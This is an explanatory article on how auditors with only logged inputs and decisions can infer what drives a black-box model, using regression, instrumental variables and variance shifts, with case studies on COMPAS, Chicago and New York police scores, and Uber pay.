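# Inferring which inputs drive a black-box model's decisions from natural variation in its deployment data

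## What an outside auditor sees and why it can be ambiguous

A black-box model is a deployed system whose inputs and decisions outsiders can record but whose workings they cannot see. Banks use such models to grant loans, online platforms use them to rank and remove posts, and landlords use them to set rents. To find out which inputs drive the decisions, an auditor would normally change one input, run the model again and compare the results. Auditors who cannot do this must rely on the natural variation in their records of the model's inputs and decisions, which might come from a volatile season, a new city or a different group of users.

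Econometricians faced this problem long before software audits existed, because they cannot rerun an economy with a different interest rate. They and statisticians who study causation developed most of the methods an outside auditor could use. Researchers have rarely tried these methods on AI systems, so the case for using them in audits rests largely on argument.

### Records instead of queries

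The usual black-box audit assumes that the auditor can send the model test inputs. In *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* (Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2022), for example, the auditor can submit any input and see the output, but cannot see the model's parameters or intermediate computations. The paper uses this access to test whether a demographic group was underrepresented in a model's training data. The auditor trains a substitute model on balanced data, queries both models, and checks whether a simple classifier can tell the models apart more easily for one group than for the other. On a standard measure of detection, where 50 per cent is chance and 100 per cent is perfect, the method scored between 80 and 100 per cent. The audited firm does not need to cooperate, because companies often sell query access to their models.

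A log-only auditor is an outside examiner who has records of a model's inputs and decisions but cannot query or alter the model. The model may run inside a firm that doesn't sell access to it, or its inputs may include things an outsider cannot fabricate, such as five years of a tenant's payment history. Sometimes the operator has already replaced the version that made the decisions, and only the records remain. Outsiders also worked from records when they examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

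### Access in late 2026

European law comes closest to giving outsiders access to logs. Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, lets vetted researchers request data from very large services to study systemic risks. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Those rules, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), give examples of what researchers can request: users' engagement histories, the data used to personalise recommendations, content moderation records, prices, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different versions of a feature to different users. Platforms should also provide codebooks and changelogs. For an auditor who has only logs, a changelog may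 be as useful as the data because it can show when the model itself changed. A/B test results are even more useful because they record real experiments, although the platform chose which ones to run.

The DSA governs online platforms of every size, but Article 40 applies only to those that the European Commission has designated as very large, a category with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was designated on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT was designated as a search engine and that it is still unclear how far the duties apply to the rest of the chat service. As an example of the access right in use, they cite the research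 group AlgorithmWatch, which is using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. Very large services must also undergo independent audits and explain their algorithms to regulators (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but those duties do not give outside researchers access to records.

It is less certain how much data the researchers will get. They have to name the data they want and show that the request is necessary and proportionate, which is hard if they don't know what the platform stores. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* calls this a "data standoff". Platforms should publish catalogues of their data, but the catalogues need not be complete. Neither the DSA nor the detailed rules define "data", and Annabell (2026) found in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms have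 read the word narrowly to mean aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. An auditor who wants to connect decisions with inputs needs a record of each decision with the inputs that produced it, which monthly totals don't provide.

In the United States the arrangements are voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) back the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether each company's safety controls work. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company can therefore meet the hiring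 deadline without settling what the auditor may look at. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and presented this as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

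Assessors who work with a laboratory can probably run its models, so they are poor examples of auditors who have only logs. A researcher under Article 40 is a much better example. Another is someone examining a small commercial system that neither arrangement covers, who might obtain its records through a court or a regulator.

### What it means for an input to drive a decision

Write the model as

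decision = *f*(logged inputs, hidden inputs)

where *f* is whatever the software does. Logged inputs appear in the auditor's records. Hidden inputs are things the model uses that the records omit. An input drives a decision if changing that input alone, with every other input fixed, would change the decision. When both are numbers, the response coefficient β (beta) is the amount by which the decision changes when the input rises by one unit.

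Because of the word "alone", the definition above excludes indirect influence, which many people care about. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes it from direct influence using the example of redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A lender's decision rule can leave out race and use the zip code instead. In a segregated city the zip code stands in for race, so race influences the outcome indirectly. Under that definition, the zip code drives the decision and race does not. That finding would not clear the lender, but the auditor would know to look at the zip code next. The auditor could then use census data to measure how closely zip codes follow race in the city, without any access to the model.

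Both kinds of influence are easier to measure when the auditor can query the model. The standard test for direct influence is to replace one input with random noise, run the model again and record how far its accuracy drops. To capture indirect influence, Adler and colleagues also alter the other inputs, as little as possible, until nobody could predict the removed input from them, and then rerun the model on the altered data. An auditor who has only logs can't run either test. Accuracy also differs slightly from the measure used here, since an input can change many decisions without changing their overall accuracy.

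### When ordinary regression is enough

Take an invented model that sets rents for a group of apartment buildings. Each week it reads a demand signal *x*, the number of enquiries from prospective tenants, and sets a price deviation *d*, the gap between the rent it asks and the building's standard rent. Both are percentages above or below their usual level. The rule inside the model is

*d* = 0.5*x* + ε

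where ε (epsilon) is the combined effect of the hidden inputs. The response coefficient is 0.5: when enquiries run 1 per cent higher, the model asks half a per cent more rent. The auditor has the weekly pairs of *x* and *d*, does not know the rule, and wants to find the 0.5.

The ordinary tool is regression, which fits the straight line that lies closest to the recorded points. It rests on two quantities. The variance of *x* is the average squared distance of *x* from its mean, and it measures how much *x* moves. The covariance of *x* and *d* is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The regression slope is the ratio of the two:

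slope = Cov(*x*, *d*) / Var(*x*)

For example, three weeks with signals of −2, 0 and 2 and price deviations of −1, 0 and 1 have a covariance of 4/3 and a variance of 8/3, which makes the slope 0.5. Putting the model's rule into the formula shows when this works in general:

slope = 0.5 + Cov(*x*, ε) / Var(*x*)

All the difficulty comes from the last term. If the logs contain every input, ε is zero and the slope is exactly 0.5. If some inputs are hidden but have no covariance with *x*, the slope still settles on 0.5 as the weeks accumulate. Huntington-Klein (2021) points out in *Identification by Heteroskedasticity* (heteroskedasticity is variance that differs between regimes or depends on another variable) that this condition is weaker than it may seem. The other influences on the outcome need only be uncorrelated with the input, and they can still be related to it, for example through a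 U-shaped relationship.

The same reasoning extends to many inputs and to curved responses, if the regression is flexible enough to follow the curve. Regression on the logs recovers *f* if every input is logged, the inputs vary independently enough, and decisions do not affect later inputs, but only over the range that the logs cover. If enquiries never rose more than 10 per cent above normal, the logs hold no information about how the model would treat a surge of 30 per cent. Within the logged range, an auditor needs no change of regime and no special method when these conditions hold.

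A program reads its inputs from definite places, so its operator could in principle log them all, whereas nobody can list everything that influences an economic outcome such as inflation. Better logging is therefore the first thing for an auditor to request. Methods that exploit natural variation are for auditors who have made that request and not received the logs.

### Hidden, entangled and mismeasured inputs

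Suppose the model uses an index of competitors' rents, *c*, which the logs omit. Let enquiries, *x*, and *c* each have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.6 because both rise in a busy market. If the true rule is *d* = 0.5*c*, the model does not use enquiries. The slope of *d* on *x* is still 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the auditor wrongly concludes that enquiries drive rents. If the rule is *d* = 0.5*x* + 0.5*c*, the slope is 0.8, although the true coefficient on *x* is 0.5. Ten more years of logs would make the auditor more confident in these estimates without correcting them.

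Complete logs can still be ambiguous when inputs always move together. If a model receives both enquiries and visits to the building's website, and the two are equal in every record, then a model that responds only to enquiries, with a coefficient of 0.5, makes the same decisions as one that responds only to visits with that coefficient, or one that gives each a coefficient of 0.25. Any pair of coefficients that adds up to 0.5 fits perfectly. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that more than one set of coefficients fits the data, however much the auditor collects. Precision is a separate matter, and more data does improve it. If the two inputs had a correlation of 0.99 instead of 1, identification would hold, but with any random scatter in the decisions the auditor would need about fifty times as many records as for uncorrelated inputs to reach the same precision.

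Measurement error in the log can also distort the auditor's estimates. The log may contain a rounded value, a value from an hour earlier, or a value with noise added to protect privacy. Suppose the model follows the rule *d* = 0.5*x*, with no hidden inputs, where *x* has variance 1. The log records *x* plus an unrelated error that also has variance 1. Regressing *d* on the logged value then gives a slope of 0.25, half the true value, because half of the variance in the log is error that had no effect on the model's decisions.

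With more than one input, logging errors can make the wrong input look like the main driver, which is worse than an underestimate. The data might also include an accurately logged input, again with variance 1, that the model ignores but that has a correlation of 0.8 with the true signal. Regression on both then gives the faulty record of the signal a coefficient of about 0.13 and the ignored input about 0.29. The ignored input gets the larger coefficient because it tracks the true signal better than the faulty record does.

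### Feedback in the rent-setting model

Tenants react to rents, so the signal that the model reads depends partly on what the model did. Let enquiries fall by 1 per cent when the rent rises by 1 per cent. The full example then has two equations:

*d* = 0.5*x* + ε

*x* = −*d* + *v*

Here *v* is outside demand, which moves with things like a new employer in town. The −1 in front of *d* is the feedback coefficient ϑ (theta), the change in the input when the decision rises by one unit. Assume that *v* and ε are unrelated. Both equations hold within the same recorded week, and solving them together gives

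*x* = ⅔(*v* − ε)

*d* = ⅓(*v* + 2ε)

The hidden inputs now affect *x*. When they push the rent up, enquiries fall, so *x* and ε have a negative covariance even though ε is unrelated to outside demand. If *v* and ε each have variance 1, then Var(*x*) is 8/9 and Cov(*x*, *d*) is −2/9, so the slope is −0.25. An auditor who trusted this slope would report that the model cuts rents when demand rises, when its rule actually raises them.

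A better analysis of the same logs would not help, because quite different models would also have produced them. In each row below, *x* has variance 8/9, *d* has variance 5/9, and their covariance is −2/9.

| What the model does | β | ϑ | Variance of *v* | Variance of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises rents when enquiries rise (the truth) | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ignores enquiries | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
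| Cuts rents when enquiries rise | −0.25 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.5 |

If *v* and ε are normally distributed, the weekly pairs contain no information beyond their averages and those three figures. There are four unknowns, so the response coefficient is not identified, and these rows are only three of the infinitely many combinations that fit.

Feedback causes this bias only when there are also hidden inputs. If ε were zero, every recorded point would lie on the line *d* = 0.5*x*, however tenants behaved. Exact timing also helps. The model receives a signal before it sets a rent, so an auditor with a record of each decision can pair it with the signal that came just before. The bias returns if the hidden inputs persist, because whatever raised the rent last week has lowered this week's enquiries and is still raising the rent. Aggregated datasets of the kind that Annabell describes would discard the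 order of events, so an auditor could not use even this partial remedy.

### What a change of regime can add

A regime is a period, place or population in which the inputs follow one distribution. If the operator does not retrain the model at the same time, a shift from one regime to another can give an auditor some of the information an experiment would, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. Such a shift can help with all four problems, but under different conditions for each.

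Inputs that vary together are the easiest case, because the auditor needs only data in which they vary separately. If a lender's model received both race and zip code, an auditor might be unable to separate their effects using records from a highly segregated city, but might be able to with records from a more mixed one.

The other three problems each require something to stay constant while the input changes. For hidden inputs, their covariance with *x* must stay the same when the variance of *x* changes. For a mismeasured input, the error must stay the same size while the true signal becomes more variable. For feedback, the volatility of outside demand must change while that of the hidden inputs does not.

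Sometimes a regime change provides an instrument, a variable that moves an input but is unrelated to every other influence on the decision. The start of the university term could serve as an instrument for enquiries if the model does not read the academic calendar and no hidden input follows it. Any shift in average rents at the start of term must then come through enquiries. Huntington-Klein extends the idea from averages to variances. If an event makes an input noisier and the input drives the outcome, the outcome should become noisier too. The arithmetic is sound, but Huntington-Klein could not name a setting where the assumptions clearly hold, and had little sense of how to judge whether a hidden cause's variance stays constant.

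In the rent example, suppose that the variance of outside demand rises from 1 to 4 in a volatile season while that of the hidden inputs stays at 1. The regression slope moves from −0.25 to 0.2 although the model's rule has not changed, and the auditor can use that change to recover the 0.5. But competitors' rents may also vary more in a volatile season. If both variances rise to 4, the slope stays at −0.25 and every row of the table still has a counterpart that fits, so the second season does not help the auditor choose among them.

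## Audits that worked from recorded decisions alone

Several auditors have studied deployed models from records without using any change of regime. Such audits can most easily establish whether decisions differ between groups of people. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined a model that the Dutch tax administration used to detect childcare-benefit fraud. The institute had only counts of correct and incorrect past decisions for each group, yet its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes the case and reports that auditors of public-sector models usually have only a sample of inputs and outputs.

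If the records contain the model's actual decisions, an audit can compare groups reliably even when some inputs are hidden, but small samples make the comparison unreliable. Zaccour and colleagues simulated an audit of a model that predicts reoffending, with a true racial gap of 7 percentage points. In more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 records, the wrong group appeared disadvantaged. With 500 records, this happened in a quarter of samples. Finding out which inputs produced the decisions is harder, because hidden inputs then matter a great deal.

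### Training a transparent imitation

The best-known attempt is *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018). The auditor has a table that records, for each person, some or all of the black-box model's inputs, the risk score the person received, and what happened afterwards, such as whether the person defaulted on a loan. The auditor trains two models on this table. The mimic model predicts the risk score from the inputs and is trained to minimize mean squared error. The outcome model uses the same inputs to predict what happened afterwards.

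Both models have an additive form:

prediction = *h*₀ + *h*₁(*x*₁) + *h*₂(*x*₂) + …

Each *h* is a curve fitted to one input, and the auditor can add terms for pairs of inputs. Because the contributions add up, the curve for age shows how many points the mimic model gives to each age when the other logged inputs stay fixed. Its slope estimates the response coefficient, which may differ between young and old. The auditor can also subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic's. If the difference is positive at age 30, the score treats 30-year-olds as riskier than the outcomes warrant. To separate real differences from noise, Tan and colleagues refitted both models on many subsets of the data and calculated confidence intervals from the spread of the results.

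The subtraction makes sense only if the two models use the same scale, and they don't always. For example, a score used by the Chicago police had little relation to actual risk below about 350 points, but above that, risk rose steeply with the score. In such cases the researchers first transformed the score to make its relationship with the outcomes linear, so the resulting curves describe the transformed score.

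### Two scores whose inputs were known

Tan and colleagues tested the method on a score whose formula they knew. Other researchers had proposed the score for judging whether someone stopped by the New York police was carrying a weapon. It gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 point if the officer also saw or heard signs of criminal activity, and 1 point for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues applied the formula to 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 recorded features, and trained a mimic model on the results. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave every other feature a weight of 0.

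This was an easy test because the formula is a sum, the table contained all its inputs, and nothing else affected the score. An ordinary linear model also reproduced the scores perfectly.

The Chicago score was harder to audit because the police department had built it for real use and not published the formula. The score estimates the chance that a person will be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The department released arrest data with 16 features and stated that the score used 8 of them. When Tan and colleagues gave the mimic model all 16, its curves rose and fell for the 8 used features and stayed flat for the 8 unused ones, which included race and sex. The outcome model did give weight to the unused features, so they carried information about shootings, and the mimic could have picked them up by mistake if they had been proxies for something else.

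The test relied on the department's own statement for the correct answers. The mimic was also imperfect. Its typical error was about 17 points on a scale of 0 to 500, compared with 14 for a random forest, a more flexible model that is harder to interpret, so the additive curves had evidently missed part of the rule. The Chicago result is good evidence that the method can tell used inputs from unused ones, but weaker evidence that it gets the shape of each input's effect right.

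### A test for hidden inputs

An auditor of an unfamiliar model does not know whether the table is missing inputs the model uses. Tan and colleagues therefore devised a test that uses the errors of both the mimic model and the outcome model. Suppose a score uses an input missing from the table, such as unemployment, that also predicts reoffending. Unemployed people will then have higher scores than the mimic model predicts and will reoffend more often than the outcome model predicts, so the two models' errors will be correlated. If the correlation is zero, the table is unlikely to lack any input that both affects the score and predicts the outcome.

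The team ran the test on four scores. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS. The intervals for the Chicago score, the stop-and-frisk score and a credit rating from the lender Lending Club all lay between 0.00 and 0.03.

A correlation of about 0.1 is small, but the mimic model of COMPAS also had a typical error of about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and neither a linear model nor a random forest did better. The data covered fewer than 7,000 people, so the researchers tested whether the model needed more records. Training on only 1,000 people raised the error to 2.1, and adding 3,000 people whose outcomes were unknown lowered it to 1.98. Because more records barely helped, missing inputs were the more likely cause of the error.

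The test cannot detect a hidden input that has no bearing on the outcome, even though an auditor would want to know about it. If a lender marked down applicants for the first letter of their surname, the mimic model would make errors, but they would be unrelated to the outcome model's errors and the correlation would stay at zero. The negative result for the stop-and-frisk score also means little, since the mimic had almost no errors to correlate. A positive result does not show which curves are wrong. A hidden input that is unrelated to the logged ones makes the mimic less accurate but does not bias its curves.

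For COMPAS, the mimic and outcome models showed closely matching effects for prior offences. They differed on race. The score put African Americans at higher risk, and white defendants at lower risk, than the outcomes warranted. The models also differed on 18- and 19-year-olds, whom the mimic model rated as low risk although they seemed to reoffend most. Tan and colleagues listed missing inputs among several possible explanations and did not claim to know which was right.

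### Reconstructing COMPAS from its lowest scores

*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) examines the same score but starts from the documentation published by its vendor, Northpointe. The company collects 137 variables through a questionnaire and combines some of the answers into subscales, such as history of violence. It then computes two raw scores, one for crime in general and one for violent crime, each as a weighted sum of subscales, the defendant's current age and their age at first arrest. Finally, it converts each raw score into a number from 1 to 10.

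The researchers could compute only 15 of the 40 items in the questionnaire's subscales from public records. They had none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse.

The figure of 137 is disputed. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the company, by then trading as equivant, objected to a 2018 article that used the figure. It said the risk assessment has "six inputs only" and that most of the other variables are used to assess a defendant's needs. Rudin and her co-authors later put the number of questionnaire items used in the violence score at up to 26. Much of the gap disappears if one counts each subscale as a single input.

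With so many items missing, Rudin and colleagues did not try to fit the whole score. They looked at the lowest scores recorded at each age. Their argument begins with a weaker version of the documented formula:

raw score = *f*(age) + *g*(age at first arrest) + subscale terms

It needs the following assumptions:

- The score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input.
- The subscale terms are never negative, so a worse record or a worse questionnaire answer cannot reduce the score.
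- At any given age, the lowest possible score belongs to someone whose first arrest is the current one and whose subscale terms are all zero.
- The data contain at least one such person at most ages.

If all this holds, the lower edge of a plot of scores against age traces the combined effect of age through *f* and *g*, because the two ages are equal for everyone on the edge.

The rent-setting model shows why comparing minimums can work when regression fails. Suppose the rule is *d* = 0.5*x* + ε with no feedback, and the hidden input ε is always either 0 or 2. In quiet weeks *x* is 0, and ε is 0 three times out of four. In busy weeks *x* is 4, and ε is 2 three times out of four. The average price deviation is then 0.5 in quiet weeks and 3.5 in busy ones, which gives a regression slope of 0.75. The lowest price deviations are 0 and 2, which give the correct slope of 0.5. The hidden input is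 high more often in busy weeks, which raises the average, but it is still sometimes 0, so it doesn't change the minimum.

Because the method relies on minimums, a few bad records can badly distort its results. Rudin and colleagues argued that a computer program adds no noise to its scores, so anything out of place must be a data error. They first fitted a smooth curve to the lower edge, then removed people who fell more than 0.05 below it, fewer than ten for each score, because they thought the recorded ages were probably wrong. This is reasonable, but it also removes the points that could have contradicted the assumptions. The final fit used 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violence score, none of whom had any known criminal history.

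The result was a bent line for each score:

| Score | Age range | Fall in raw score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General | Up to 33.27 | 0.056 |
| General | 33.27 to 49.82 | 0.033 |
| General | Over 49.82 | 0.021 |
| Violence | Up to 21.77 | 0.205 |
| Violence | 21.77 to 34.51 | 0.070 |
| Violence | 34.51 to 47.91 | 0.040 |
| Violence | Over 47.91 | 0.026 |

### The vendor's formula and its reply

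The COMPAS formula in Northpointe's practitioner guide multiplies age by a fixed weight. If age affected the score only in this way, the lower edge of the scores plotted against age would be straight. It is curved, so Rudin and colleagues concluded that the documentation was probably wrong.

Another possibility is that the data contain too few people with zeros on every subscale. The researchers' assumption that there were enough seemed to hold for the subscales they could compute, but they could not check it for work and education. If hardly any teenagers had a zero on that subscale, because few had finished school or held a steady job, the lower edge would be too high at the youngest ages and would bend even if the true effect of age were a straight line. The violence score falls most steeply before 22, where one would expect this problem.

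Northpointe's reply made that explanation less likely. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes two company representatives, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who called the guide's formula "clearly informal" and wrote that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker took the remark about transformations to mean that the company may well transform age before weighting it. They found the word "informal" less convincing, since the guide prints an equation. Still, the company did not confirm the bent line, and nobody outside the company has been able to check it against the real formula.

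Another of the company's objections revealed that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. Using charges, and after subtracting the age effect, they had found little sign that criminal history affected either score, which would be strange for a tool that predicts crime. When they repeated the analysis for the general score with arrests, a clearer lower edge appeared. At least part of the apparent weakness of criminal history therefore came from counting charges instead of arrests.

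### What became of the finding about race

The dispute matters mainly because of a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, and ran a regression that controlled for criminal history, later reoffending, age and gender. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely than white defendants to be predicted to commit a future crime, and 77 per cent more likely to be rated a higher risk for violent crime.

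That regression sorted defendants into three broad age bands and treated everyone in a band as the same age, although the score falls with each year of age. Black defendants in the county were younger. Their median age at assessment was 27, against 33 for white defendants, so they would tend to be the younger members of a band and to have higher scores for that reason alone. The regression would count that difference as an effect of race. The preprint of the study, *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), had described the flaw as assuming a straight-line effect of age. The published version corrected this to age bands, which weakens the objection a little but doesn't remove it.

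Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their own age curve from each score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. For the general score, adding race reduced a linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562, and the other types of model improved by similar amounts. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

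"Weakly" is debatable. With race coded as two groups, a linear model's error could fall by that much only if the gap between the groups were at least about 0.22 raw points. For a defendant under 33, a four-year difference in age changes the score by about the same amount. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that the formula contains race, and the documented formula doesn't. It could come from the unseen answers about work, education and drugs, which the researchers expected to be highly correlated with race.

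The reconstruction therefore removes most of the support for ProPublica's claim that race had an effect of its own, but it does not show that race had none. It does not affect the separate finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, because that comparison between groups requires no assumption about the formula. Rudin and colleagues dispute what this finding means, because a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under also makes more such errors for Black defendants.

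### Why complete logs settled the question and incomplete ones did not

Rudin and colleagues also rejected the model that Tan's team built to imitate COMPAS. They thought an additive model was probably the right form, but argued that an analysis limited to ProPublica's features was invalid. If age is correlated with survey answers missing from the data, the imitation's age curve will include some of their effect and so be wrong. The slope on enquiries was wrong for the same reason when competitors' rents were hidden.

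The youngest defendants may be an example. The mimic model rated 18- and 19-year-olds as low risk, while the lower edge implies that age adds most to their scores. If teenagers tend to have low values on some unseen subscale, such as substance abuse, that would lower the mimic's curve for age. But only 3 per cent of the people in the data were aged 18 to 20, so the curve may be unreliable at those ages.

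Tan and colleagues have a partial answer. Their test had already indicated that inputs were missing, and they were mainly interested in the difference between two models that lack the same inputs, the mimic and the outcome model. Suppose a hidden input rises by δ for each year of age, and each unit of it adds *a* to the score and *b* to the actual risk. The mimic's age slope is then wrong by *a*δ and the outcome model's by *b*δ, so their difference is wrong by (*a* − *b*)δ. If the score weights the hidden input correctly, *a* equals *b*, the errors cancel and the comparison is sound. Even then, the comparison shows only whether the score overrates the risk of a given age, not how much age drives the score. An auditor also cannot confirm that *a* equals *b* for an input missing from the logs.

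Rudin's team acknowledged that outsiders cannot verify the conclusions of the lower-boundary method. The method also relied on a vendor's guide for the general form of the score. Many machine-learning models are not sums of separate terms, and have inputs that raise the output for some people and lower it for others. The lowest outputs of such a model may not trace the effect of any one input.

In the stop-and-frisk and Chicago tests, the table contained every input that the score was known to use, so the mimic model could not misattribute a missing input's influence to another column. Ordinary regression also works under these conditions. With COMPAS, 25 of the 40 subscale items were missing and were probably related to age and race. The recorded data therefore could not determine the formula, and the two teams relied on different assumptions. Zaccour and colleagues attribute such disputes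 mainly to poor access to data.

### Uber's pay records before and after a new pricing system

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a more recent audit, used records that Uber drivers had requested under their right in UK data protection law to a copy of their own data. Working with a non-profit for gig workers, the researchers pooled the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. In early 2023 Uber began replacing its fixed commission with dynamic pricing, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The inputs include location, time, the probability of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

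Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25 per cent, as the company had said, but the trip-level records showed that the median share rose to 29 per cent and that Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips. It took the largest shares from the most expensive trips. These findings describe the records and do not depend on a theory of how the pricing system works.

Binns and colleagues also trained linear models to predict a driver's pay from more than 60 variables, such as distance, duration and time of day. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. They concluded that dynamic pricing had made drivers' earlier experience a poor guide to their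 pay.

Their other results make this less certain. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, which would be unlikely if Uber had completely changed how it calculated pay. A change in the logs may be part of the explanation. In February 2022 the field for the original fare stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and it seems to have started showing it again a year later. A model trained on 2022 data can therefore fail badly even if the pay rule is much the same.

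Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing at the same time, and drivers may have altered their behaviour in response. Models trained and tested on 2023 trips scored 0.86, but distance and duration could account for much of that score as proxies for factors that Uber does not disclose, so the good fit does not identify the inputs. The pricing rule and its inputs both changed in 2023, so an auditor could not use the large change in the records to estimate a response coefficient.

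## Comparing two regimes: shifts in the average and in the variance

Unlike Uber's change of pricing system, some events change a model's inputs but not its rule. They may shift an input's average, or make the input more variable without shifting its average.

### A shift in the average

In the rent-setting example, the model's rule is *d* = 0.5*x* + ε and enquiries follow *x* = −*d* + *v*, so *x* = ⅔(*v* − ε) and *d* = ⅓(*v* + 2ε). Suppose a large employer opens in town and outside demand, *v*, is 3 points higher on average from then on, while the average effect of the hidden inputs, ε, stays the same. The average of *x* then rises by 2 and the average of *d* by 1:

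β = change in average *d* / change in average *x* = 1 / 2 = 0.5

This ratio, 0.5, is the coefficient in the model's rule. A regression on only the weeks before the employer arrived, or only the weeks after, gives −0.25 instead. Feedback doesn't change the ratio because it shrinks both changes by the same factor. If tenants ignored rents, enquiries would have risen by 3 and rents by 1.5, and the ratio would still be 0.5.

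Averaging both sides of the model's rule shows what the calculation depends on:

ratio = 0.5 + change in average ε / change in average *x*

The last term disappears only if the event leaves the average of the hidden inputs unchanged. Economists call this the exclusion assumption, meaning that the event may affect the decision only through the logged input. Suppose the model also reads a local employment index that the logs omit, and the new employer raises ε by 1 through that index. Enquiries then rise by 1.33 and rents by 1.67, so the ratio is 1.25, two and a half times the true coefficient. The same thing happens if the operator adds 1 per cent to every rent in the month the employer arrives, because ε then includes the addition. The two pairs of averages give only one ratio, so the auditor has nothing to compare it against. A second event of a different kind, if the auditor can find one,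 should give the same ratio.

The event must also move the input far enough to give a precise estimate. With 50 unrelated weeks on each side and both variances equal to 1, the ratio is typically off by about 0.1. If the employer had raised demand by 0.3 instead of 3, the typical error would be around 1, and the auditor could not be confident of the sign.

The calculation comes from the economist Philip Wright. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) reconstructs his work in modern notation. In 1915 Wright reviewed a book by Henry Moore, who had found that the price of pig iron rose when output rose and called this a law of demand. Wright answered that rainfall affects business conditions, and through them the demand for iron, so Moore's figures probably lay closer to the supply curve. Manufacturers who quadrupled their output to get higher prices would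 not have got them. An auditor who trusts the slope of −0.25 makes much the same error as Moore.

In an appendix to a 1928 book on tariffs, Wright showed how to estimate a demand curve using something that shifts supply but not demand, such as the weather for crops. The shift changes both the price and the quantity sold, and the change in quantity divided by the change in price gives the slope of the demand curve. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) applies the same argument to whiting, a fish whose supply depends on the weather but whose demand does not. For the rent auditor, the new employer plays the role of the weather, and the model's rule takes the place of the demand curve.

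### A shift in the variance

Often no event shifts the average cleanly, but the data vary much more in some periods than in others. Rigobon (2003), in *Identification Through Heteroskedasticity*, showed how to use a difference in variance between two regimes to separate the effects that two quantities have on each other. Lewis (2018), in *Robust Inference in Models Identified via Heteroskedasticity*, traces the idea back at least to Fisher's work in 1965, and Milunovich (2026), in *Identification through Heteroskedasticity in One Lemma*, finds it in Wright's 1928 book.

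A single regime gave the auditor three figures (two variances and a covariance) for four unknowns. A second regime adds three figures but only two unknowns, the new variances of *v* and ε, because β and ϑ stay the same. With six figures and six unknowns, a unique solution is possible but not guaranteed.

The table shows the rent example in a calm season and in three alternative versions of a turbulent one. An auditor sees only the last four columns.

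| Season | Var(*v*) | Var(ε) | Var(*x*) | Cov(*x*, *d*) | Var(*d*) | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 1 | 0.889 | −0.222 | 0.556 | −0.25 |
| Only demand more variable | 4 | 1 | 2.222 | 0.444 | 0.889 | 0.2 |
| Both more variable, demand more so | 4 | 2 | 2.667 | 0 | 1.333 | 0 |
| Both four times as variable | 4 | 4 | 3.556 | −0.889 | 2.222 | −0.25 |

Start with the case in which only demand becomes more variable. Taking the covariance of each side of the model's rule with *x* gives

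Cov(*x*, *d*) = β Var(*x*) + Cov(*x*, ε)

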